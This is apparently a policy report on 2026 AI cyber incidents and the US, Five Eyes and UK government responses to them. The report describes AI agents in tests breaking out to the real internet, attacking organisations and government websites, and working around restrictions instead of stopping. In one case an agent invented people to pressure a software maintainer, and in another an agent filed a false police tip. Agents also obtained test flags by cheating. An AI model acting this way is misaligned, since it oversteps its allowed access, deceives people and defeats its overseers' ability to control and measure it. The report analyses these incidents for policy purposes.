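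Anthropic described the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was harsher on the models, saying they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence to fit what they already believed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, a wider search found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests by the same partner.

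AISI had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* reviews 122 runs of one exercise and finds that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

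In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported that the agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department site.

The evidence suggests that these actions did little damage. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) uses the word "infiltrated", which is stronger than outside research supports. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research laboratory Transluce, examined public web archives and found two crude, failed hacking attempts, on the Education Department and on Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed sites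 belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The researchers found no case in this data of an agent reaching information that was not already public. They did not confidently attribute the two hacking attempts to OpenAI.

The agents at the Education Department site were apparently looking for school statistics. They made more than 200,000 requests, and the data they wanted matched a research-test question about school counsellors and bullying, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). So a model could try hacking when an ordinary research task proved difficult, even if it was not taking a hacking test.

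Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and employees' everyday use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam.

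Across these incidents, testers had relied on barriers and instructions that were too weak for the models they were testing.

### How long detection took

The organisations running the tests usually found out late, and often because someone else had noticed first.

| Incident | First known activity | Who noticed, and when | How authorities learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unplanned internet access on 26 May; first logins to Hugging Face on 10 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Someone notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed, according to Reuters' sources |
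| Three organisations attacked by Claude | April | Anthropic on 24 July | Anthropic told the victims, but its report mentions no notice to a government |
| AISI's own test | 25 July | AISI on 28 July | AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day |
| Education Department website | 17 June | Transluce, by 25 September | Transluce told the department |
| Philadelphia police website | July | Anthropic, after a delay of about two months | Anthropic reported it |

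AISI was the quickest. Its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff shut down the tests within an hour. But the agents had already been active for three days. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so it found them through its general security monitoring. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, confirms that AISI briefed the authorities later that day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In a letter from his office, Rep. Casar pointed out that the company's systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it had let the tests continue both times. He also complained that OpenAI had still not said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says that one team saw some of the activity in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not understand what it meant. Fifty-four days passed between the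 first unplanned internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate properly.

OpenAI initially said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Hugging Face could still have discovered it earlier, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. If OpenAI noticed the activity only after the FBI had been notified, as the sources told Reuters, someone else must have notified the FBI, most probably Hugging Face.

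Companies were sometimes slow to disclose what they knew. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of the wiki as a message board. OpenAI also learned of its agents' activity on US government sites long after the event, according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Philadelphia's police called the delay in their case "unacceptable".

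Claude broke into three organisations. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. The models had mostly used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so a criminal could have entered the same way and stayed just as long.

### What a test can show about crime

None of these break-ins was AI-enabled cybercrime, since nobody was trying to gain from them, but they could easily have been mistaken for it. For several days Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not that the agent was OpenAI's. An agency that saw only Hugging Face's records might have counted the intrusion as crime or espionage, which is another reason to be careful with totals of AI-related attacks.

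A range test measures what a model can do when someone wants it to attack, pays for the computing and removes its safeguards. Criminals differ in all these respects. They want money and will usually take the easiest way to get it. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security practitioner's essay, argues that opportunistic attackers do not need newly discovered flaws because flaws that are years old still earn them enough. Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of unknown flaws. The firewall break-ins and most ARTEX attacks fit his argument, since weak passwords and neglected systems were enough. Few criminals have to do anything as difficult as finding an undiscovered route through Zero Energy.

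Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job, and the low cost of the December runs makes that more plausible. An attempt cost $168, while one criminal using Claude in 2025 demanded ransoms of $75,000 or more. But the $168 covers only the model's work inside the network. A criminal would also have to get into the network, obtain a model that does not refuse, and collect and launder the money.

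The largest difference between the tests and real crime is the lack of defenders in the tests. The Hugging Face incident provides some of the missing evidence, because the agents attacked a working company with a security team and got a long way before the team stopped them. OpenAI argued that the incident showed that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". That is right, but OpenAI's agents also had an enormous amount of computing power and did not need to make a profit. Many kept working on tasks that a criminal would have abandoned.

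A low score on a range, however, does not guarantee that a model is safe. In AISI's summer tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder. Yet attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models and broke into real organisations. A range tests whether a model can take control of one entire network, while an attacker can try thousands of networks and ignore the difficult ones. A model that succeeded only 1% of the time would probably fail all ten attempts on a range, but an attacker who used it against 2,000 targets would still have about 20 victims.

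Tests are more useful as an early warning. On a set of short hacking tasks in the same summer tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If it stayed at four or five months, anyone might be able to download a model with the Astra models' abilities in the first half of 2027, and its developer could not enforce safeguards on it. AISI cautioned that the measured gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the sudden improvements that began with Mythos Preview. The gap was also wider on ranges than on short tasks.

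The events of 2026 only partly support the early-warning argument. The tests gave good warning of how capable agents were becoming, but were a poor guide to which models attackers would use. In April AISI showed that a model could take over a weakly defended network by itself, and by autumn agents were attacking weakly defended organisations around the world. But criminals and state hackers had been using agents in real attacks since 2025, with people doing the parts the models could not. They did not wait for Mythos, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used it.

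The warning also depends on accurate scores and uninterrupted testing, and the summer's incidents exposed problems with both. Most of the OpenAI agents involved had already obtained their flags by cheating, so a tester who looked only at the flags would have overestimated their skill at the assigned task. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, then resumed it by the end of August with stricter rules for testers. The pause came while the White House was completing a scheme that depended on developers' willingness to have their models tested.

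## What the US government changed, and in response to what

The US government was testing frontier models by agreement with their developers well before criminals used AI agents on any scale. During 2026 it gave the NSA a leading role in that testing, signed an accord with AI companies and set up a task force to deal with them. Some of these steps came before the attacks that might seem to explain them, so those attacks cannot have prompted them.

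### The testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026

In August 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make the tests public and left out other frontier developers. AI-enabled crime is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the agreements. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists only 27 attacks in 2024, and the first well-documented extortion with a coding agent came a year after the agreements.

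President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required companies that trained the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement was therefore introduced before AI-enabled crime was a serious concern and removed before the first major cases became public. Even the changes made in 2026 were modest compared with what was in place in 2023.

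In May 2026 the institute that had signed the first agreements, by then called CAISI, made similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, but CAISI already had two such agreements and might have sought more anyway.

### How the June order took shape

The White House's reaction to Mythos is easier to trace. After Anthropic's announcement, technology companies quietly met White House officials to discuss AI and cybersecurity, particularly Mythos, according to a Politico report relayed in Cilluffo's *Director's note*. Commentators also linked the subsequent executive order to Mythos. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway, traced the order to Anthropic's decision to withhold the model.

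The Miami Herald reported that the administration first considered making reviews of new models compulsory, then dropped the idea. Trump was due to sign a later, voluntary version in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quoted Politico's description of the change as a victory for the AI industry.

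In the weeks before the order, government officials argued mainly over how much review the industry could undergo without losing ground to China. Several AI-enabled attacks were public by then, including the extortion campaign of 2025 and the firewall break-ins of early 2026. Anyone who thought pre-release testing would stop such attacks could have cited them to defend the longer review, but if anyone did, the argument did not succeed.

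### What executive order 14409 does

The order deals separately with defence, frontier models and crime. The text in the Federal Register explains its purpose only in general terms. According to the text, advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations", and the government should work with industry to protect public and private computer systems. The text mentions no particular attack or model.

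The defence provisions had the shortest deadlines. Within 30 days, the military and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritise cyber defence, and CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including access to frontier models where appropriate.

The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, check what they found and decide which fixes to distribute first. This is a sensible response to a model that can find serious flaws faster than anyone can repair them. It would have done less for the victims of the firewall break-ins, because those attacks relied on weak passwords.

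The White House later announced that it had set up such a group. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (Rozen) gives the fullest account of the thinking behind it. Officials worried that "bad actors" could use new models to exploit weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and energy networks rely on. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that developers of open-source models had joined, but did not name them. Funding may be a problem because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

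For frontier models, the order told several agencies to develop a secret set of hacking tests and a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models score well enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The public text gives no threshold. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can then offer the government early access to a covered model and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

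In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu also found no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The article recommends that the tests be checked by research centres that work for the government and take no money from AI developers.

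The order's provision on crime tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It specifically mentions criminals who use AI agents to access data. Officials were therefore thinking about AI-enabled crime by June 2026, before ARTEX became public. But they responded by prosecuting the criminals, and nothing in this part of the order applies to the companies whose models the criminals use. The provision also has no deadline.

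### One model suspended, and many put to use

The government went much further with one model. By 9 July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which mentions this in a single clause and names neither the model nor the law the government relied on. The June order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing under the order's own terms, but that restriction does not affect any other legal powers.

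The suspension is the only known case in 2026 of US officials exercising the strongest form of control, deciding whether people can use a model. The available explanation is that they acted because of what the model could do. Anthropic later reported finding no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, which makes it less likely that an actual crime prompted the suspension.

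Security agencies also wanted to use the models themselves. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in national security work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says the military had signed agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence command, that is working out how to use such models safely. General Joshua Rudd leads both organisations, so he decides which models are dangerous enough for review and is also in charge of putting models to use.

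The Congressional Research Service expects the review period to give agencies time to examine a model for offensive as well as defensive purposes. An agency might therefore want a month of early access to a model that is good at hacking even if there were no cybercrime.

### The testing framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline. It did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

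*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large AI companies had read the White House framework for testing AI models by September, but most open-source developers had not. Companies that know the tests can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that don't. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needed to see it because lawmakers were considering their own AI laws. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

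The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and quickly received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them. The administration agreed in September to release more records but later withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

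If the test questions were not secret, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and hackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they apply less to the rules about who takes part, what happens after a worrying result and how long the government keeps a model.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework covers Chinese models, which were chosen by most of the ARTEX users whose software researchers examined. Stanciuc describes a scheme for America's most advanced models, but the June order refers to "AI models" without specifying nationality, so the NSA could measure a Chinese model against its benchmark. Early access, however, depends on the developer offering it, and a Chinese company has little reason to give an American spy agency its unreleased work. The agencies have to wait until a Chinese open-weight model is released,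 as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The scheme therefore probably gives the government advance notice only of models from American companies and perhaps a few friendly foreign ones.

The framework appeared a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but Trump had set its deadline on 2 June, when neither company had publicly reported an intrusion. The summer's break-ins therefore cannot explain why there was a framework or why it was ready in August, though they may have affected its contents.

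### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed what they called an Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), but no court could enforce it. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The audits are supposed to be independent, and the accord leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

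Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A promise can still have some effect when the government is a large customer and can put pressure on a company in other ways. The companies had also just given the White House reasons to ask for one. OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its agents had been looking around in US government websites, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI development to slow down.

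Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force within a week of the signing. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's first job was to carry out the accord, and its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. The Associated Press reported that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

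Choosing a spy chief to lead the work was a change, because the Commerce Department had been the main point of contact since 2024 for companies that wanted their models tested. In November, officials at its testing centre, CAISSI, were informally reporting to a White House office at the administration's request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA was absent from the new project. That omission is odd if the purpose was to fight AI-enabled crime, since CISA helps the victims of such attacks.

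The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

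The task force's leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems.

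The warning about delayed notification suggests that the task force was originally meant to address the summer's testing incidents, which the companies had often been slow to find and disclose. The warning has little relevance to a gang that installs ARTEX and connects it to a Chinese model, because the gang would not notify anyone. The planned reporting system is broader because it would also cover jailbreaks, which are one of the main ways criminals get help from commercial models.

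### Decisions and stated reasons

The table lists the main decisions in order and places them on the four-degree scale, which runs from warnings to power over release. Some decisions fall outside the scale because they imposed nothing new on AI developers.

| Date | Decision | Degree of change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary testing | Research on models' abilities and risks |
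| May 2026 | CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary testing | Part of CAISI's work on dangerous abilities |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order 14409 | Voluntary testing, with better defence and more prosecutions | "New national security considerations" |
| By 9 July 2026 | Suspension of access to an Anthropic model | Power over release, in one case | The model's hacking abilities, by the Congressional Research Service's account |
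| 3 August 2026 | Completion of the testing framework announced | Voluntary testing | The June order required it |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six AI companies | Voluntary promises | A preference for cooperation over regulation |
| Early October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force; charter on 15 October | None yet, but incident reporting planned | To carry out the accord and get earlier notice of incidents |
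| By 6 November 2026 | Justice Department task force | Nothing new for developers | Misuse by "bad actors at home or abroad" |
| 12 November 2026 | Task force meeting on attack reports | Reporting standards under discussion | AI-powered attacks on critical sectors |
| 13 November to 5 December 2026 | FBI and CISA alerts | Warnings | Attacks with ARTEX and similar software |

Officials cited misuse more directly as the year went on, but the decisions they justified by citing it did not restrict AI developers. The strongest control in the table, the suspension, came early and concerned one company.

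### What was left for crime to explain

The attacks of autumn 2026 cannot have caused the June order. The FBI says the developer of ARTEX released it in July, after Trump had signed the order. The attacks also came too late to explain the August framework, whose deadline the order had set.

It is harder to tell whether AI-enabled cybercrime prompted the Super Intelligence Force. Criminals were using ARTEX by August at the latest, and the Chinese group Storm-0940 by September, so agencies might have known of some attacks when Trump announced the task force. But the attack on ConnectWise's backup service happened on the day the task force adopted its charter, and most of "Black October" came later. The summer's testing incidents, the September disclosures and the pressure on AI companies all came first, and the task force's early statements were about them.

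Earlier attacks could have contributed to the June order. The public knew about the extortion campaign from August 2025, about the Chinese espionage with Claude from November and about the firewall break-ins from February 2026. For more than seven months after the first of these reports, the administration set up no new scheme for testing frontier models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order lists the administration's other actions on AI in that period, including an order against state AI laws in December and a national cyber strategy in March. Then Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Trump signed the testing order eight weeks later. One comparison proves little, but this timing is what one would expect if the new model mattered more than the earlier attacks.

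The March strategy shows that better cyber defence was a priority before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard much about Mythos, so the parts of the June order that deal with federal networks might have come about anyway. The testing scheme is the hardest part of the order to explain without Mythos.

The two explanations are also more connected than their dates suggest. Mythos alarmed officials because somebody might use a model like it to attack a bank or a hospital. Rozen describes their worries as being about misuse, and earlier attacks had shown that criminals and state hackers would use whatever models they could get. Without those attacks, officials might have seen a model that finds software flaws mainly as a help to the people who repair them. Crime probably made the warning about Mythos more believable, even if no particular crime led to the order.

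The June order is fairly good evidence that officials changed their policy because they feared what criminals and hostile states would do with the next generation of models. There is much less evidence that a rise in actual AI-enabled cybercrime caused the change. Officials gave no figures for such a rise, the order mentions no attack, and testing unreleased models is a poor remedy for existing crime.

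Members of Congress were also pressing for more, including the two senators whose letter Johnson (2026) described in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. With so many pressures at once, it is impossible to say exactly how much crime influenced the October decisions.

### What officials might have known in secret

This account relies on public information, and security agencies often know about an attack months before the public does. Anthropic took about two months to announce the Chinese espionage campaign, and the FBI's ARTEX alert came about three months after attackers began using the software. By June 2026 the NSA or the FBI may well have known of AI-enabled attacks that are still not public, and those attacks may have influenced the order.

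Secret attacks would be a good explanation for the NSA's central role, the classified benchmark and the instruction to prosecutors that mentions AI agents by name. They would also give the White House a reason to keep the framework hidden, if the tests imitate methods that an agency saw in a real break-in.

Even if officials had secret evidence of a wave of attacks, other features would remain puzzling. Trump knew whatever his agencies chose to tell him, yet he sent back the May draft because he feared it would slow the industry. The final order allowed a shorter review than the draft had. Officials could also have mentioned the evidence without giving details, as CISA did in November when it referred to "numerous incidents", and this would have helped them argue for stricter rules.

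The NSA mainly monitors foreign governments and protects classified networks, so if it saw hidden attacks before June, many of them were probably espionage. Those attacks would be stronger evidence that hostile states' use of AI changed American policy than that cybercrime did. The records that could settle this, such as intelligence briefings from April and May 2026 or earlier drafts of the order, are not public.

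### How Washington responded to the autumn attacks

The government responded to the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly with advice, prosecution and plans for sharing information. CISA and the FBI told organisations how to defend themselves. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to ensure that nobody misuses the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). It is the new body most clearly concerned with crime, and it follows from June's instruction to prosecutors. The department created it a week before the FBI's ARTEX alert, but the FBI is part of the department and must have already known about many of the attacks.

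Clayton's task force turned to real attacks on 12 November, the day before the alert. It discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). One idea was to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

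Constantin presents the meeting as a response to agents that attack without any human instruction, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as the clearest case. The administration's phrase, "AI-powered cyberattacks", also covers attacks by criminals and spies. Officials probably had both kinds of incident in mind, and a reporting system could be used for both. The standards for developers were still under discussion in mid-November, and Constantin does not report whether they would be compulsory. If they become so, they will amount to the third degree of change, a reporting duty.

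In the three weeks after the FBI's alert, the agencies issued more warnings and guidance, but apparently no new federal rule for AI developers. Three weeks is a short time for any government to write a rule, and the task force has until February. But officials had already been emphasising defence before the worst attacks. At a conference in September, Cairncross said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had exposed long-standing neglect of basic security. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI and CISA's director, Nick Andersen, made much the same point there, CyberScoop reported.

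Their view fits the evidence that agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. It also suits an administration that does not want to regulate AI companies, so it would be wrong to treat the emphasis on defence as purely technical. Both motives lead to the same policy, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

The defensive approach depends on victims and companies telling each other and the government what they have seen. A 2015 law shields businesses from liability under wiretap and surveillance rules when they monitor their networks and share threat information. The law was due to expire in December 2026. Unless Congress renews it, company lawyers may advise against sharing information just as the task force is trying to collect more of it.

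## What Britain and other allies changed

America's closest allies faced some of the same attackers in 2026 but responded differently. Canada issued a warning, Britain proposed new legal powers, and the European Union (EU) gained the power to enforce a law it had adopted in 2024. If AI-enabled attacks were the main reason for tighter rules, the countries that suffered most from them should have changed their rules the most.

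### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, three weeks after President Trump signed the American testing order, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Its six signatories include Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC and two Americans, Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the NSA. The warning does not mention testing AI models, although the NSA had just received the leading role in the American scheme.

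The agency heads predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They did not say what would count as a transformation or set a date, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. CyberScoop understood them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would be widely available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them.

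The statement contains no cases, test results or figures to support the forecast, and CyberScoop noted that the agency heads cited no classified sources. The agency heads wrote that AI makes attacks easier and faster, that it shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that adversaries were already using it. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the changing risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale, a reason based more on what new models can do than on how much crime there had been.

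The agencies asked organisations to do five things:

1. Connect fewer systems to the internet and isolate those that do not need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Practise responding to a break-in before one happens.

They acknowledged that none of this was new. They also recommended using AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier or notice unusual behaviour on a network.

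By early December, less than six months later, CISA's findings on ARTEX and similar frameworks had confirmed the predictions about the speed and scale of attacks, and AISI's test results had confirmed those about how quickly models would improve.

The evidence that frontier models had transformed crime is weaker, since most of the ARTEX users researchers studied relied on cheap Chinese models and old weaknesses. The PHP scare in October only partly tested the warning about shorter deadlines, and it brought no reported mass exploitation in its first days. CyberScoop's more specific forecast is harder to judge. The public could use Fable 5, but only with its safeguards, and open-weight models were still several months behind in AISI's summer tests.

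The advice suited the attacks that followed, and CISA repeated much of it in November.

### Britain's plans of October 2026

British ministers were considering stronger measures before the autumn attacks became widely known. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that on 4 September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

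On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced the government's own plans in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He promised more use of AI to defend government systems and a way to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said the government might amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill, already before Parliament, covers the security of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

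The defensive work was the most advanced. In two pilot programmes, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential", so the total may include some that no attacker could have used. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a separate monitoring service had already helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

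The plan for incidents was at an earlier stage. The NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working out how the government should respond if AI agents caused serious harm. The Cabinet Office expected such an incident to spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Ministers also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, in which an agent almost causes harm.

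Narayan's reasons for the plans included AI-enabled attacks on businesses and public institutions, fraud with deepfakes, blackmail with fake nude images, and agents that act beyond their instructions. He gave no figures for these. The day after his statement, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and attack methods. Crime was one of the government's stated concerns, but the incident plan was aimed more at accidents like those of the summer.

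### A possible duty on AI developers

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government proposed an amendment on AI to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

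In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) gives a much broader interpretation. In Smith's view, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The power would apply to these companies through their customers. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the government might treat the model's developer as a critical supplier to an essential service.

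Both descriptions may be accurate, because a power to investigate incidents would be of little use if developers could refuse to answer questions. The clause's effect would depend on later rules, especially on which developers count as critical suppliers. A model popular with criminals might not be covered if no British hospital or power company used it.

Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause late, leaving Parliament little time to examine it, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI had found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. This suggests that a country with few frontier developers of its own risks getting models later, or not at all, if it adds rules. The figures don't measure the effect of the new clause, which was not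 yet law.

Some companies agreed that incident reporting should be compulsory but doubted that it would be enough. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that developers also needed to monitor their agents, since they could not report an incident they had not noticed. She cited an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security products, but the slow detection of the summer's break-ins supports her point.

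The bill was still before Parliament on 28 November, four days after the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also make technology providers tell customers about significant incidents. This would help victims learn about attacks sooner, but it is separate from any duty to test an AI model.

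*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that in November Britain had no statutory power to get access to AI models or stop their release, and no compulsory incident reporting. It recommended legislation to fill these gaps, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The incidents it cited as reasons for public distrust were AI agents escaping from tests, entering government systems and bypassing safeguards, rather than a rise in crime.

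### AISI still needs permission

AISI tests models with their developers' permission. The committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model or any action if AISI and the developer disagree about its safety.

In practice AISI also needed the US government's cooperation. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest models, and that AISI had since resumed its work. Narayan gave Parliament a milder account, saying that Britain had worked with developers and the US government to "retain" access. AISI was testing American models in late July and evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October, so any complete interruption lasted less than three months.

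A British law could require a developer to cooperate with testing if it wanted to sell its model in Britain. But compulsory testing would still depend partly on the US government, because British law could not easily override an American order forbidding the developer to share an unreleased model with foreigners.

### Why Narayan thinks testing is not enough

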